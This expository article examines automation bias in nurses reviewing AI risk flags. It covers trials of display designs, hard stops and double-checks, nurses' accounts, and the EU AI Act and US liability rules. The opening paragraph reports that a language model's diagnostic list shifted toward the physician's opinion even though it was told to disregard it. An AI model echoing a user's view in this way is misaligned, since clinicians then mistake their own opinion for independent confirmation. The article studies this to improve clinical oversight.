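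The trial also found that a language model's output can shift toward the clinician's opinion. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it received the physician's answers first and in 3% when it produced its list first. Its instructions were to disregard the physician's opinion. If a nurse gives a language model her view first, its agreement may only reflect her own opinion, so the model should produce its analysis before it receives hers.

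Judgement-first review is also less independent if only flagged patients enter the navigator's queue. Even with the score hidden, the navigator knows that Ruth has a flag before she opens the chart. The clinic could mix in a few unflagged patients without marking them. Four a week would take 24 minutes at six minutes each. With the Huntsman model, about 9% of unflagged encounters led to an emergency visit, so the extra charts would include a missed patient about once every three weeks. They would also give the clinic a small, regular sample of the patients its software misses.

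### Selective display

With selective display, the software shows a prediction only when it is likely to be right and otherwise leaves the clinician to decide without one. Evaluations of this design have typically been simulations that assume clinicians who see no prediction decide exactly as they would without any software. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states.

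The participants treated patients with acute respiratory failure, as in the same research group's heatmap experiment. Patients could have one or more of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or none of them, and each condition had its own treatment. Every clinician saw three cases without AI and then six with it. Three of those six included at least one prediction that the researchers had marked as potentially harmful.

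The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of every wrong prediction and a few correct ones. Before they could continue, they had to tick a box confirming that the model might or might not have predicted the condition, and that they should make their own assessment. About 11% of the withheld predictions were correct. The researchers included these because no real system would choose perfectly which predictions to withhold.

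The table covers only the conditions with a potentially harmful prediction.

| | No AI | All predictions shown | Harmful predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients who needed the treatment but didn't get it | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Patients who got the treatment but didn't need it | 40% | 55% | 41% |

(The rows come from separate statistical models, so the error rates don't combine exactly into the accuracy figures.)

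Withholding the predictions removed almost all of the extra needless treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. When a patient needed a treatment, clinicians left it out 41% of the time if the software wrongly rated the condition unlikely, and 42% of the time if it displayed a message deferring to them. For these patients, the message was apparently as misleading as the wrong prediction. About 11 more out of every 100 who needed treatment went without it than when clinicians worked without AI.

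Jabbour and colleagues suggest two explanations. Clinicians may have read the message as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, despite the box they had ticked. Or the predictions that remained on the screen may have drawn their attention away from the missing one. Suppose a patient has both heart failure and pneumonia, and the software reports that heart failure is likely but withholds its prediction for pneumonia. A clinician who prescribes diuretics for the heart failure already has an explanation for the breathlessness and may not consider pneumonia. Clinicians also rated the cases as slightly harder when the software withheld a prediction, so they don't seem to have ignored the message.

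The experiment always presented the cases without AI first, so tiredness could have contributed to the later errors, although it wouldn't easily explain why missed treatment rose and needless treatment didn't. The researchers also compared each group's decisions with unaided decisions, not with the other group's, so the gain from 50% to 55% is less certain than the harm from wrong predictions.

Sixty-six participants were nurse practitioners or physician assistants. Wrong predictions cut their accuracy by 18 points, compared with 10 for physicians. Withholding those predictions recovered 13 of the 18 points, compared with 2 of the 10 for physicians, but the nurse practitioners and physician assistants still missed treatment at a rate 10 points higher than without AI. The researchers didn't test the subgroup differences for statistical significance. The differences suggest that selective display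 might help nurses more than physicians, while leaving both groups with more missed treatment than without AI.

For an oncology queue, the main obstacle is deciding which flags to withhold. The researchers knew the correct diagnoses, but a clinic's software can't identify which of 100 patients with scores near 24% will stay out of the emergency department. If it could, it wouldn't flag them. Withholding the less certain flags would have the same effect as raising the threshold.

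Selective display makes more sense when the input is poor. If Ruth's last blood test were three months old, the software could withhold her score and keep her in the queue with a note such as "No estimate: blood tests out of date. Assess as usual." If she were left off the list instead, the navigator couldn't tell whether her score was withheld or low. Nobody appears to have tested whether such a note would prevent the missed cases that Jabbour and colleagues found.

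### Behavioural nudges

A nudge leaves the AI's answer on the screen and adds a cue meant to make the reader examine it. In a 2026 trial, Qazi and colleagues randomly assigned 72 physicians in Pakistan, all with training in AI, to diagnose six written cases with or without a nudge. The physicians could open a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 for each case, and the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

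The nudge had two parts. The first told physicians how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests. The second was a traffic light for the particular case. According to the registration that Qazi and colleagues filed for the trial, three language models from different companies each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the colour:

- red if it was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy
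- orange if it was above that level but below 100%
- green only if it was 100%

Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 85%. Ratings of 90%, 80% and 70% average 80% and would produce a red light. Ratings of 98%, 95% and 92% average 95% and would still produce only an orange one.

Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging because the same research group had earlier found that wrong recommendations lowered trained physicians' scores by 14 points. However, the two trials used different physicians and different versions of ChatGPT, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

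The 7.6 points are an average across the three cases with wrong recommendations and the three with right ones. If the nudge had no effect when the recommendation was right, it raised scores by about 15 points when it was wrong. The average would be almost the same if the nudge raised scores by 20 points when the recommendation was wrong but lowered them by 5 when it was right, by making physicians doubt good advice. A clinic would need to know which of these happened, because a nudge that lowers scores when the recommendation is right is less worthwhile if the software is usually correct.

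The lights may also work better in a trial than in a clinic. The researchers inserted the errors into the recommendations, and one of the three models that rated them was GPT-5.1. A model may easily detect a mistake that someone else inserted into its text but give a high confidence rating to its own mistake. The other two models offer some protection against this, unless all three have learned the same error. And if green requires complete certainty from all three, many good recommendations will get an orange light, which physicians could learn to ignore.

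A navigator could use the first part of the nudge straight away. "Of 100 patients with a flag, about 26 had an emergency visit" is easy to display and takes seconds to read. But the trial tested the two parts together, so it can't show whether this sentence would help by itself. A traffic light suits a forecast less well, because a second model given the same chart would have no better basis for predicting whether Ruth will need emergency care. The second model could still check whether the explanation text matches her chart.

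### Hard stops and override reasons

A hard stop blocks an action until the clinician takes an extra step, usually a call to the pharmacy. Prescribing systems adopted stronger alerts because prescribers paid little attention to ordinary ones. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues attribute the modest results of earlier drug-interaction alerts to prescribers' low response (*Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, 2010).

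In another trial published that year, Strom's team tested what they called a nearly hard stop at two academic hospitals in Philadelphia. The stop targeted orders combining warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can make warfarin dangerous. The team randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to the stop or to standard practice and counted a success when the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

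Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, reports a success rate of 57.2% with the stop and 13.5% without it. But the university's review board ended the trial early, after six months, because the stop had delayed treatment for four patients who needed a drug immediately. Two had waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin.

The stop appeared 194 times. At the control group's rate, clinicians would have dropped the drug about 26 times, but they dropped it 111 times, so the stop changed about 85 decisions. Four patients had known delays, or about one for every 21 decisions changed. Penn Medicine says that none of the four came to harm, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the stop "actually hurt people".

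A hard stop increases deference by making it harder to disagree with the software. That can be worth doing when the software is nearly always right and the danger is severe, but even then, it failed the few patients who were exceptions. Most patients with an oncology flag are exceptions. If Ruth's navigator had to spend five minutes getting a supervisor's approval for every flag she rejected, rejecting 74 false flags would take more than six hours, and referring the patients would be much easier.

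Requiring nurses to give a reason when they override a flag is a milder form of the same pressure, because they can accept a flag with one click. The reasons can help the people who maintain the software, but a busy nurse may pick the first one on the list or accept the flag to avoid giving one. Asking for a reason either way would at least remove the extra step for disagreeing.

The clinic could also reverse the stop, blocking the referral until the navigator enters one fact that the score didn't include. For Ruth, "low albumin" wouldn't count, but "new vomiting since Tuesday" would. This would prompt the navigator to make a phone call or check the clinical notes. It would also delay help for a patient whose only warning signs were already in the score, so the clinic would need an easy exception for urgent cases. The Philadelphia trial is a reason to expect exceptions, but it provides no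 other evidence about this kind of stop.

### A second checker

Hospitals have long asked a second nurse to check certain medicines before the first nurse gives them. The check is supposed to be independent, meaning that each nurse works from the original order without knowing what the other found. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) describes a study in which observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital.

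The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of those doses. Nurses independently checked 36 of them, or 1.0%. For 92.5% the check was primed, and for the rest it was incomplete or missing. An audit that counted signatures would probably have found high compliance. But where double-checking was required, it was not significantly associated with fewer errors (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). A double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, so the primed checks alone took about 350 hours of nurses' time.

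Nurses also double-checked about a quarter of the doses for which the rules didn't require it. Errors were less likely with these voluntary checks (odds ratio 0.71, 0.54 to 0.95). Nurses may check more carefully when they have a doubt, but those who ask for an optional check may also be more careful in general. An observational study can't separate these explanations.

Experiments give better evidence on whether a second nurse can help. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (2018), on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, summarises a simulation in which two nurses identified more medication errors than one. In a newer simulation with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals, nurses caught 77.7% of the planted errors with independent double-checks and 66.3% with single checks.

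That gain is smaller than two independent checks would produce. If each nurse missed 33.7% of errors independently of the other, both would miss only about 11%, and the pair would catch 89%. The actual pairs caught far fewer. Some errors are probably hard for everyone to see, and some nurses relaxed because a colleague was going to check. Nurses with less than five years' experience did better when checking alone than as the first of two checkers.

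Experienced nurses caught 82.5% of errors with independent double-checks and 63.2% with single checks. Early-career nurses caught 67.0% with double-checks and 73.0% with single checks, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding a second junior reviewer in a clinic may therefore not help. Double-checks also took about five more minutes for each set of medicines.

The review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* recommends that the second nurse see the first nurse's result only after completing her own check. In a navigator's queue, the second reviewer would need to read the chart without knowing the score or her colleague's decision. Sending her only the patients the first navigator wants to refer would reveal that decision, so the clinic should also send her some whose flags the first navigator rejected.

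Reviewing all 135 flags twice would raise the invented clinic's reading time from 13.5 hours to 27. Reviewing 20 of them twice would add only two hours and would show the clinic where its navigators' judgements differ. A second reading can't supply information missing from the chart, such as the help Ruth gets from her daughter, but a phone call might.

### Training and accountability

Training is the easiest remedy to introduce, but the available trials provide little evidence of how well it works. The registration for the nudge trial required at least 10 hours of training, and the nudge still raised scores, so training had not prevented all errors. But neither that trial nor the earlier one in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had an untrained group for comparison.

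The selective-display experiment weakly suggests that experience with these tools may help. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used a clinical decision-support tool, withholding predictions raised the rate of missed treatment by 13 points over working without AI, compared with 2 points among the 78 who had used one. But the experienced group was also older, more often male and more likely to be physicians, and any of those differences could explain the result. The experiment also shows the limits of brief instruction, because everyone who saw the deferral message had just confirmed what it meant.

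A useful trial would randomly assign some nurses to practise on past flags and tell them after each one whether the patient went to the emergency department. Nurse navigators rarely get that feedback at work. The test afterwards would need to include both correct and incorrect flags, because training that only taught nurses to distrust the software could do as much harm as good.

Some hospitals instead hold a named person accountable for each decision. The two-signature rule for medicines is a version of this, but the nurses in the children's units signed without checking independently. Accountability may work better if someone examines the quality of the review as well as the signature, for instance by asking what the navigator found before she saw the score.

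### Comparing the designs

Most of these experiments used written cases or simulations, and better decisions there may not lead to healthier patients. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes a large randomised trial in which a generative AI tool improved clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change patients' short-term outcomes. The Philadelphia trial took place in live care, and its most important finding was a harm that probably would not have shown up in written cases.

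No trial has tested any of these designs with nurse navigators, so the last column in the table is a judgement based on how the navigators' queue works.

| Design | Error reduced | Error increased | Who was tested | Strength of evidence | Fit with a navigator's queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement-first review | Adopting wrong advice, in theory | Failing to benefit from good advice | 70 US physicians | One randomised trial, with no planted errors | Good if the queue includes some unflagged patients; may take about 15% longer |
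| Selective display | Needless treatment | Missed treatment | 259 US hospital clinicians, including 66 nurse practitioners and physician assistants | One randomised experiment, in which the researchers knew the right answers | Poor for false flags; possibly useful when data are old or missing |
| Nudges | Diagnostic errors overall, when half the advice was wrong | Possibly doubting good advice | 72 AI-trained physicians in Pakistan | One randomised trial, published as a preprint | Good for showing how often flags are right; doubtful for traffic lights |
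| Hard stops | Dangerous prescriptions | Delays to needed treatment | 1,981 clinicians at two US hospitals | One randomised trial in live care, stopped early | Poor if it blocks rejecting a flag; untested if it blocks a referral |
| Independent second check | Missed medication errors, mainly among experienced nurses | Less careful first checks by early-career nurses | Nurses, mostly in children's hospitals | Randomised simulations; on real wards, checks were rarely independent | Affordable for a sample of flags, costly for all of them |
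| Training | Unknown | Unknown | Physicians in Pakistan, all of them trained | No comparison with untrained physicians | Easy to add, but not enough alone |

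## Workload, authority and law

A nurse can read a chart carefully, conclude that a flag is false and follow it anyway, because rejecting it may take longer, need a colleague's agreement or expose her to blame if she is wrong. She hasn't strictly deferred to the software, since her judgement hasn't changed, but the patient gets the same needless treatment as if she had believed the flag. Better explanation text won't help her much because she has already decided the flag is false. Judgement-first review would at least record her disagreement.

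### A sepsis flag in Henderson

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, published in early 2026, describes such a disagreement. Adam Hart had been a nurse for 14 years at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. A few years ago, he was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. As the crew briefed him, the hospital's software flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse told him to take her to a room, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the hospital's protocol required.

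Hart then saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were already struggling, and he warned that the usual volume of fluid might overload her body and collect in her lungs. The charge nurse pointed to the alert and repeated the instruction, but Hart refused. A physician overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

The software only flagged possible sepsis. The protocol called for fluids in response, and the charge nurse gave the instruction to follow it for this patient. When Hart objected after examining her, he was therefore objecting to a colleague's instruction as well as an alert. The alert may have been correct. The standard volume of fluid can harm a patient who does have sepsis, so a more accurate model might not have prevented the disagreement.

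The patient's treatment changed because Hart examined her and a physician happened to be close enough to overhear his objection. Hart could refuse to start the fluids, but he couldn't order dopamine, and another nurse might have started the fluids. If the physician had been in another room, Hart's objection might only have delayed them.

This is Hart's account, and nobody can know what the fluids would have done. Fluids are a standard early treatment for sepsis, so refusing them also carries a risk. The hospital wouldn't comment on the case but said that AI "supports, not supersedes" its care teams' judgement. That policy entitled Hart to object but doesn't settle who should have decided once the charge nurse disagreed.

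Ruth Hallam's navigator has more time than Hart did, but nobody is likely to overhear her. If her clinic refers every flagged patient within a day, she needs to know whom to call to cancel a referral.

### Vague alerts at UC Davis

An alert is harder to challenge when it doesn't show what triggered it. In 2023, UC Davis Health in California introduced BioButton, a sensor worn on the chest, in its bone marrow transplant unit for cancer patients. The sensor continuously tracked vital signs such as heart rate, temperature and breathing. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there for 17 years, told Scientific American that its alerts flagged changes without giving specifics and that she often followed up on alarms and found no problem.

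Beebe was also a union representative, and the union's contract let her ask for a formal discussion before the rollout. The nurses wanted to know how the sensor would work on different body types and how quickly they had to respond to it. She says hospital leaders had few clear answers. Nurses heard that the sensor could help detect haemorrhagic stroke (bleeding in the brain) early, but Beebe pointed out that changes in heart rate, temperature and breathing come late in such a stroke. The sensor didn't measure earlier signs, such as slurred speech or difficulty waking the patient.

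UC Davis stopped using the sensors after about a year. According to Beebe, nurses detected trouble in the sickest patients much faster than the sensors did. The hospital explained that it had tested the sensors alongside its existing monitors and found no clear advantage in the alerts.

Running the new tool alongside the old ones was a sensible way to test it, because the hospital could compare them before relying on the new one. But nurses had to answer both sets of alerts during the test. A navigator testing a new score would have the same problem if the clinic kept all her existing lists of patients to call.

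### Checking as work

Modi (2026), in *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, calls confirming, acknowledging or rejecting AI output "verification work". When software marks a patient as high risk, a clinician often has to check the underlying data, acknowledge the alert and record whether she agrees, even if the answer was already obvious. Modi's paper is an argument about how hospitals should organise this work, not a trial. It cites a study by McDonald and colleagues in which clinicians who received more alerts reported a heavier workload and more emotional exhaustion, even when the alerts had become more accurate. A more accurate model may therefore not reduce the burden if it also sends more alerts.

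Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse on the rapid response team at Kaiser Permanente's hospital in Modesto, California, estimates that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. He told Scientific American that hospital policy still requires bedside staff to evaluate each one, which takes nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser replied that care teams make the decisions and that it tests and monitors its systems rigorously.

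If Mitchell's estimate is right, these alerts are nearly twice as accurate as the oncology flags described earlier, yet he still finds the checks burdensome. This may be due more to what each check involves than to the number of alerts. A bedside assessment takes longer than reading a chart, and the nurse has to leave another patient to do it. If the alerts come from the Advance Alert Monitor, the figures published in 2020 amount to only about two a day at each hospital, although the volume may have grown since.

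The clinic's rule may stay the same even when the navigator doesn't have time to check every flag. Suppose Ruth's navigator has half an hour for her queue of 11 flags. At six minutes each, she can read five charts. On average, one or two of the other six patients will be heading for the emergency department. If she refers all six without reading their charts, most of the referrals will be needless, but if she clears all six, she will probably miss someone. In both cases, the clinic's records could show 11 completed reviews.

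A nurse who visits patients at home has to travel to check an alert. In their opinion piece *AI is making nurses second-guess their expertise*, Nogueira and Gleason describe a colleague they call Maria, who cares for a man with heart failure. Remote monitoring flagged a three-pound weight gain and a rise in his blood pressure. Maria rushed over and found him laughing with his grandson after a weekend of family meals. After three false alarms in a month, she admits she is starting to delay her response while she tries to work out whether an alert is real.

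The alert was plausible, because sudden weight gain can mean that heart failure is getting worse. Maria needed a quicker way to check it than a visit. A phone call about the patient's breathing, swelling and recent meals might have been enough to decide how urgently she had to go. Of the nurses in these accounts, she works in conditions most like a navigator's, but hers is a single story from a paper that argues for a different approach to designing such tools.

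### How free nurses feel to override

Black Book Research, a commercial market-research firm, polled 202 nurses in August 2026. TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* reports that only 38% felt safe overriding AI. This question differs from the one in the Timișoara survey, which was whether nurses would override alerts. In the Black Book poll, 57% also said they had to write extra documentation to explain exceptions, and 63% said AI tools had added tasks without removing old ones.

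Some of the other answers suggest why they might not. About half of the nurses said that managers used AI-derived data in performance reviews or coaching, and 56% said managers treated AI output as objective even when it lacked context. A third were less willing to report a near miss. If that includes near misses caused by alerts, hospitals are losing some of the information they need to learn how their software fails.

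The figures are rough. Even if Black Book had chosen its 202 nurses at random, the 38% would have a margin of error of about 7 points, and the error could be much larger if unhappy nurses were more likely to respond. Only 66% used predictive risk alerts, so others may have been thinking about staffing software or tools that write notes. Some of those who didn't say they felt safe may have had no strong view. Black Book Research's *Nurses Week Report* (2026), an earlier survey of nurse managers, calls the company's work vendor-agnostic, but the company sells research and announces its findings in press releases.

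In a 2024 survey by National Nurses United, the largest US union of registered nurses, 40% of nurses in facilities with software that predicts outcomes, complications and discharge needs could not modify the scores to reflect their own judgement, according to Advisory Board (2024). Nogueira and Gleason, apparently writing about the same survey, claim that most nurses can't override the algorithm, but the 40% figure doesn't support that for risk scores. A nurse who can't change a score may also be free to ignore it. Ruth's navigator, for example, could leave the 0.24 in place and decide not to refer Ruth.

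Members of National Nurses United, a union that has criticised how hospitals use AI, also supplied the evidence for *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a November report from the AI Now Institute. The institute researches and campaigns on the effects of AI, and describes its health research as "action-oriented". The researchers held eight focus groups with 16 nurses from six states and a workshop with about 60 nurses, according to El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026). All of the nurses belonged to the union. Wells and Park acknowledge that they can't tell how common the nurses' experiences are.

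The report's most relevant claim is that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without guidance on who is responsible when a tool makes an error. Its introduction bases this claim on the union's 2024 survey and the Scientific American article, so the claim shouldn't count as separate confirmation of either.

Nurses in the focus groups also described problems with staffing, which determines whether they have time to check alerts. They said that Timpani, a scheduling program in more than 130 HCA Healthcare hospitals, had made them work six shifts in a row and had once left an intensive care shift badly short of staff. A psychiatric nurse in Missouri said that nobody at his facility could change its schedules. HCA disputes this, saying that nurse leaders can change or override the schedules and that staff get 98% of their shift preferences. It also objects that 16 people affiliated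 with a union are not a reasonable measure of the program's effects. That objection is fair against any estimate of how often these problems occur, but even one badly understaffed shift would be a safety problem.

### What hospital and nursing leaders expect

Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, sees sepsis warnings as a promising use of AI. In an interview with Hagland (2026), *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*, he describes a patient whose heart rate rises from 87 to 92, 107 and then 125 over six hours. An ordinary alarm might go off only at the last reading, but a model could detect the trend and combine it with a mild fever, vomiting and an old infection recorded in the chart. Goettl also worries that developers build tools without nurses' input and that a new tool can make nursing more burdensome. He would have a triage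 nurse help redesign triage, because an informatics specialist may not know what happens when an alert arrives during an assessment.

Software can also remove work. A nursing leader in a University of California article recalls when every emergency patient would have been subject to a labour-intensive sepsis protocol. A model now helps staff identify patients who aren't seriously at risk, so staff can concentrate on the others. This saves work if the model is right, but a patient it wrongly rules out could get less attention than before. Checking alerts can also add little work. At UC San Diego, each nurse received fewer than two COMPOSER alerts a month.

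Sentara Health, a hospital system in Virginia and North Carolina, has tried to make the checking faster. Its case managers plan patients' care after a hospital stay, which is close to what navigators do. TechTarget's *How Sentara adapted clinical AI for case management* describes a tool that summarises the chart and links its claims to the original data. During the pilot, case managers asked for a summary of changes over the previous 24 hours, which Sentara says is now the most popular feature. A navigator could use something similar to find the note about Ruth's cut hand in seconds. However, the account comes from Sentara and the tool's developer, and the links wouldn't help the navigator find facts that the summary left out.

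The American Nurses Association wants nurses to be the final authority in all care decisions, according to HIT Consultant's report on the association's 2026 consensus document. The association also considers opaque software incompatible with professional accountability. Its position has no legal force and would need interpretation in a case like Hart's, where two nurses disagreed and only the physician could order a different drug.

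### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is unusual among laws because it names automation bias. It applies to "high-risk" AI systems, and the current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Developers, whom the Act calls providers, must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. They must enable those people, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

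- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it

These duties do not apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Under the Act's amended *Article 113*, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists medical devices among these products.

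Most clinical alert software should therefore have the August 2028 deadline. MDCG (2025), the EU's coordination group for medical devices, explains that medical AI is high-risk under this route if it is both a medical device, or a safety component of one, and required by the device rules to be assessed by an outside body. MedDeviceGuide, a trade guide, says this covers devices in classes IIa, IIb and III, which leaves out the lowest class. Emergency departments may have less time. Annex III also lists systems for triaging emergency patients, so a tool that sorts patients as they arrive could fall under the December 2027 deadline.

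Some software might not have to meet either date. A model like Ruth's might not count as a medical device if its developer sold it only for planning staff time, even though nurses would use it to decide whom to call. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* also describes a grace period for systems already on the market.

Once it applies, Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require that human overseers be able to understand the system's output and reject it, and that oversight aim to prevent or minimise harm. But it sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch. Two hospitals could use the same software, with the same instructions and override button, yet nurses at one might reject 76 of 95 false flags while nurses at the other reject 19 of 95.

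Making people aware of automation bias may do little to prevent it. In Qazi and colleagues' first trial, wrong recommendations still lowered the scores of AI-trained physicians. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The hospital controls much of that context. A software company can warn Ruth's navigator about overreliance, but it can't give her more than half an hour to review 11 flags.

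Article 26 of the Act separately requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, according to Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*. If such a rule had applied in Henderson, the authority requirement would have been the difficult one to meet, because Hart had enough training to recognise the danger but no power to change the treatment. A hospital could meet this duty on paper by naming a senior physician as the overseer while a nurse with less authority handled most of the alerts.

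It is also unclear how an inspector would test for effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that traditional compliance testing can't easily address this requirement. An inspector can easily check for an override button, but to find out whether nurses use it well, the inspector would need to do something like plant false alerts and decide how many the nurses should reject.

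The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. The organisation can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. There is no such rule for clinical alerts, and the children's hospital study of medication checks suggests that requiring a second person may achieve little unless someone makes sure the two checks are independent.

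### US rules on review and disclosure

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device unless an exemption applies. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical decision support software. Among other conditions, the software must let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they are not meant to rely mainly on those recommendations. The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026, but this condition is in the statute.

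The test concerns what the clinician is able to review, and doesn't require her to review it or her employer to give her time to. Ruth's alert might meet this condition if it showed the inputs, their weights and the evidence behind the model, even if her navigator never opened the chart. That alone wouldn't settle whether the FDA regulates the software, because it must meet every condition to be exempt.

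The condition also assumes that a clinician who can see the basis for a recommendation can judge it for herself, which the experiments give reason to doubt. At Ohio State, participants could see annotated data that contradicted the prediction, and the prediction still misled them. An explanation could therefore help a product avoid regulation as a device without making the nurse's review any more reliable.

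Since 2025, another federal rule has required developers of certified health record software to give users information about the predictive tools they supply, including each tool's intended use, the data behind it and how it was tested. In December 2025, the health department proposed dropping much of this requirement, so a clinic should check what still applies before relying on it. The information could help a hospital choose a tool or set a threshold. But the rule doesn't require anyone to review a flag, and a navigator can't learn why Ruth went to the emergency department from a description of the training data.

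State laws differ, but most state policies on AI in health care focus on safety, transparency and physician oversight and largely don't address the effect on nurses, according to Nurse Ascent's *AI is already here. Are nurses being left out?*, a newsletter item based on reporting by Healthcare Brew. A law that guarantees a physician's final say would have supported the doctor in Henderson, but it wouldn't necessarily have protected Hart from discipline for refusing before the doctor arrived. A nurse who wants to know whether she can safely override an alert may have to check her state's nursing rules, her hospital's policy and, if she has one, her union contract.

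In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published voluntary guidance that recommends more monitoring than these laws require. According to slides from Florida State University, it recommends regular reports to the hospital's board on AI outcomes and adverse events, with closer monitoring of tools that inform clinical decisions. Those reports could show whether nurse review works if they included the false alerts that nurses followed and the true ones they rejected. A report on how often nurses agreed with the software wouldn't reveal either kind of error.

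### Liability for following and overriding

Nursing leaders who met at the American Nurses Association's invitation in April 2026 listed unclear accountability and liability among their concerns, according to a summary reposted by Awesome Capital (2026). In US negligence cases, courts usually consider whether the nurse acted as a reasonably careful nurse would have in the same circumstances, and whether the nurse's actions caused the injury. Those circumstances include the alert and anything the nurse found when examining the patient, so neither following an alert nor overriding one is automatically a defence.

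If Hart had given the fluids and they had injured the woman, the alert would probably have been a weak defence, because he had seen the catheter and explained the danger. If he had refused and she had died of untreated sepsis, he would have needed to show why he refused and whom he told. The result alone wouldn't settle either claim, because even a careful decision can turn out badly.

In practice, though, the four possible outcomes leave very different traces.

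| Nurse's decision | Patient was heading for harm | Patient was not heading for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the flag | The patient gets help | Needless care, with little reason for a claim unless it injures the patient |
| Overrode the flag | The record shows a warning, an override and possibly an injury | Usually nobody notices |

Out of 100 oncology flags, a navigator could correctly override 74 without anyone noticing, but if she wrongly overrode one of the other 26, the record could reflect very badly on her. She may therefore follow doubtful flags to protect herself, even if the law would have supported a careful override. Modi similarly argues that if a clinician has to write more or face a review when she departs from the software's advice, following it can seem safer than using her own judgement. The evidence on hard stops shows that making disagreement harder can also hurt patients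 who are exceptions.

The hospital and the software developer may be liable as well as the nurse. US employers are generally responsible for their employees' negligence at work, and a hospital can also be at fault for its own decisions, such as requiring nurses to review every alert without giving them time to do it. A patient might sue the developer over defective software. The developer could reply that a nurse was supposed to catch the error, so a nominal review can shift blame to a nurse who had no real chance to prevent the harm.

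*AI Charting Tools Show Racial Bias and Make Errors* reports that nurses remain legally responsible for verifying the AI-written notes they co-sign. Clicking "reviewed" on a risk flag may not have the same legal effect as signing a note, but a navigator who does it 11 times in half an hour leaves evidence that she checked charts she had no time to open.

A short note would protect the navigator better and be more useful to the next clinician. For Ruth, it might read: "Score raised by visit for cut hand. Phoned today: eating normally, no fever, vomiting or new pain. Not referred. Will call again Thursday." If the navigator had time only to read the score, she should write that instead.
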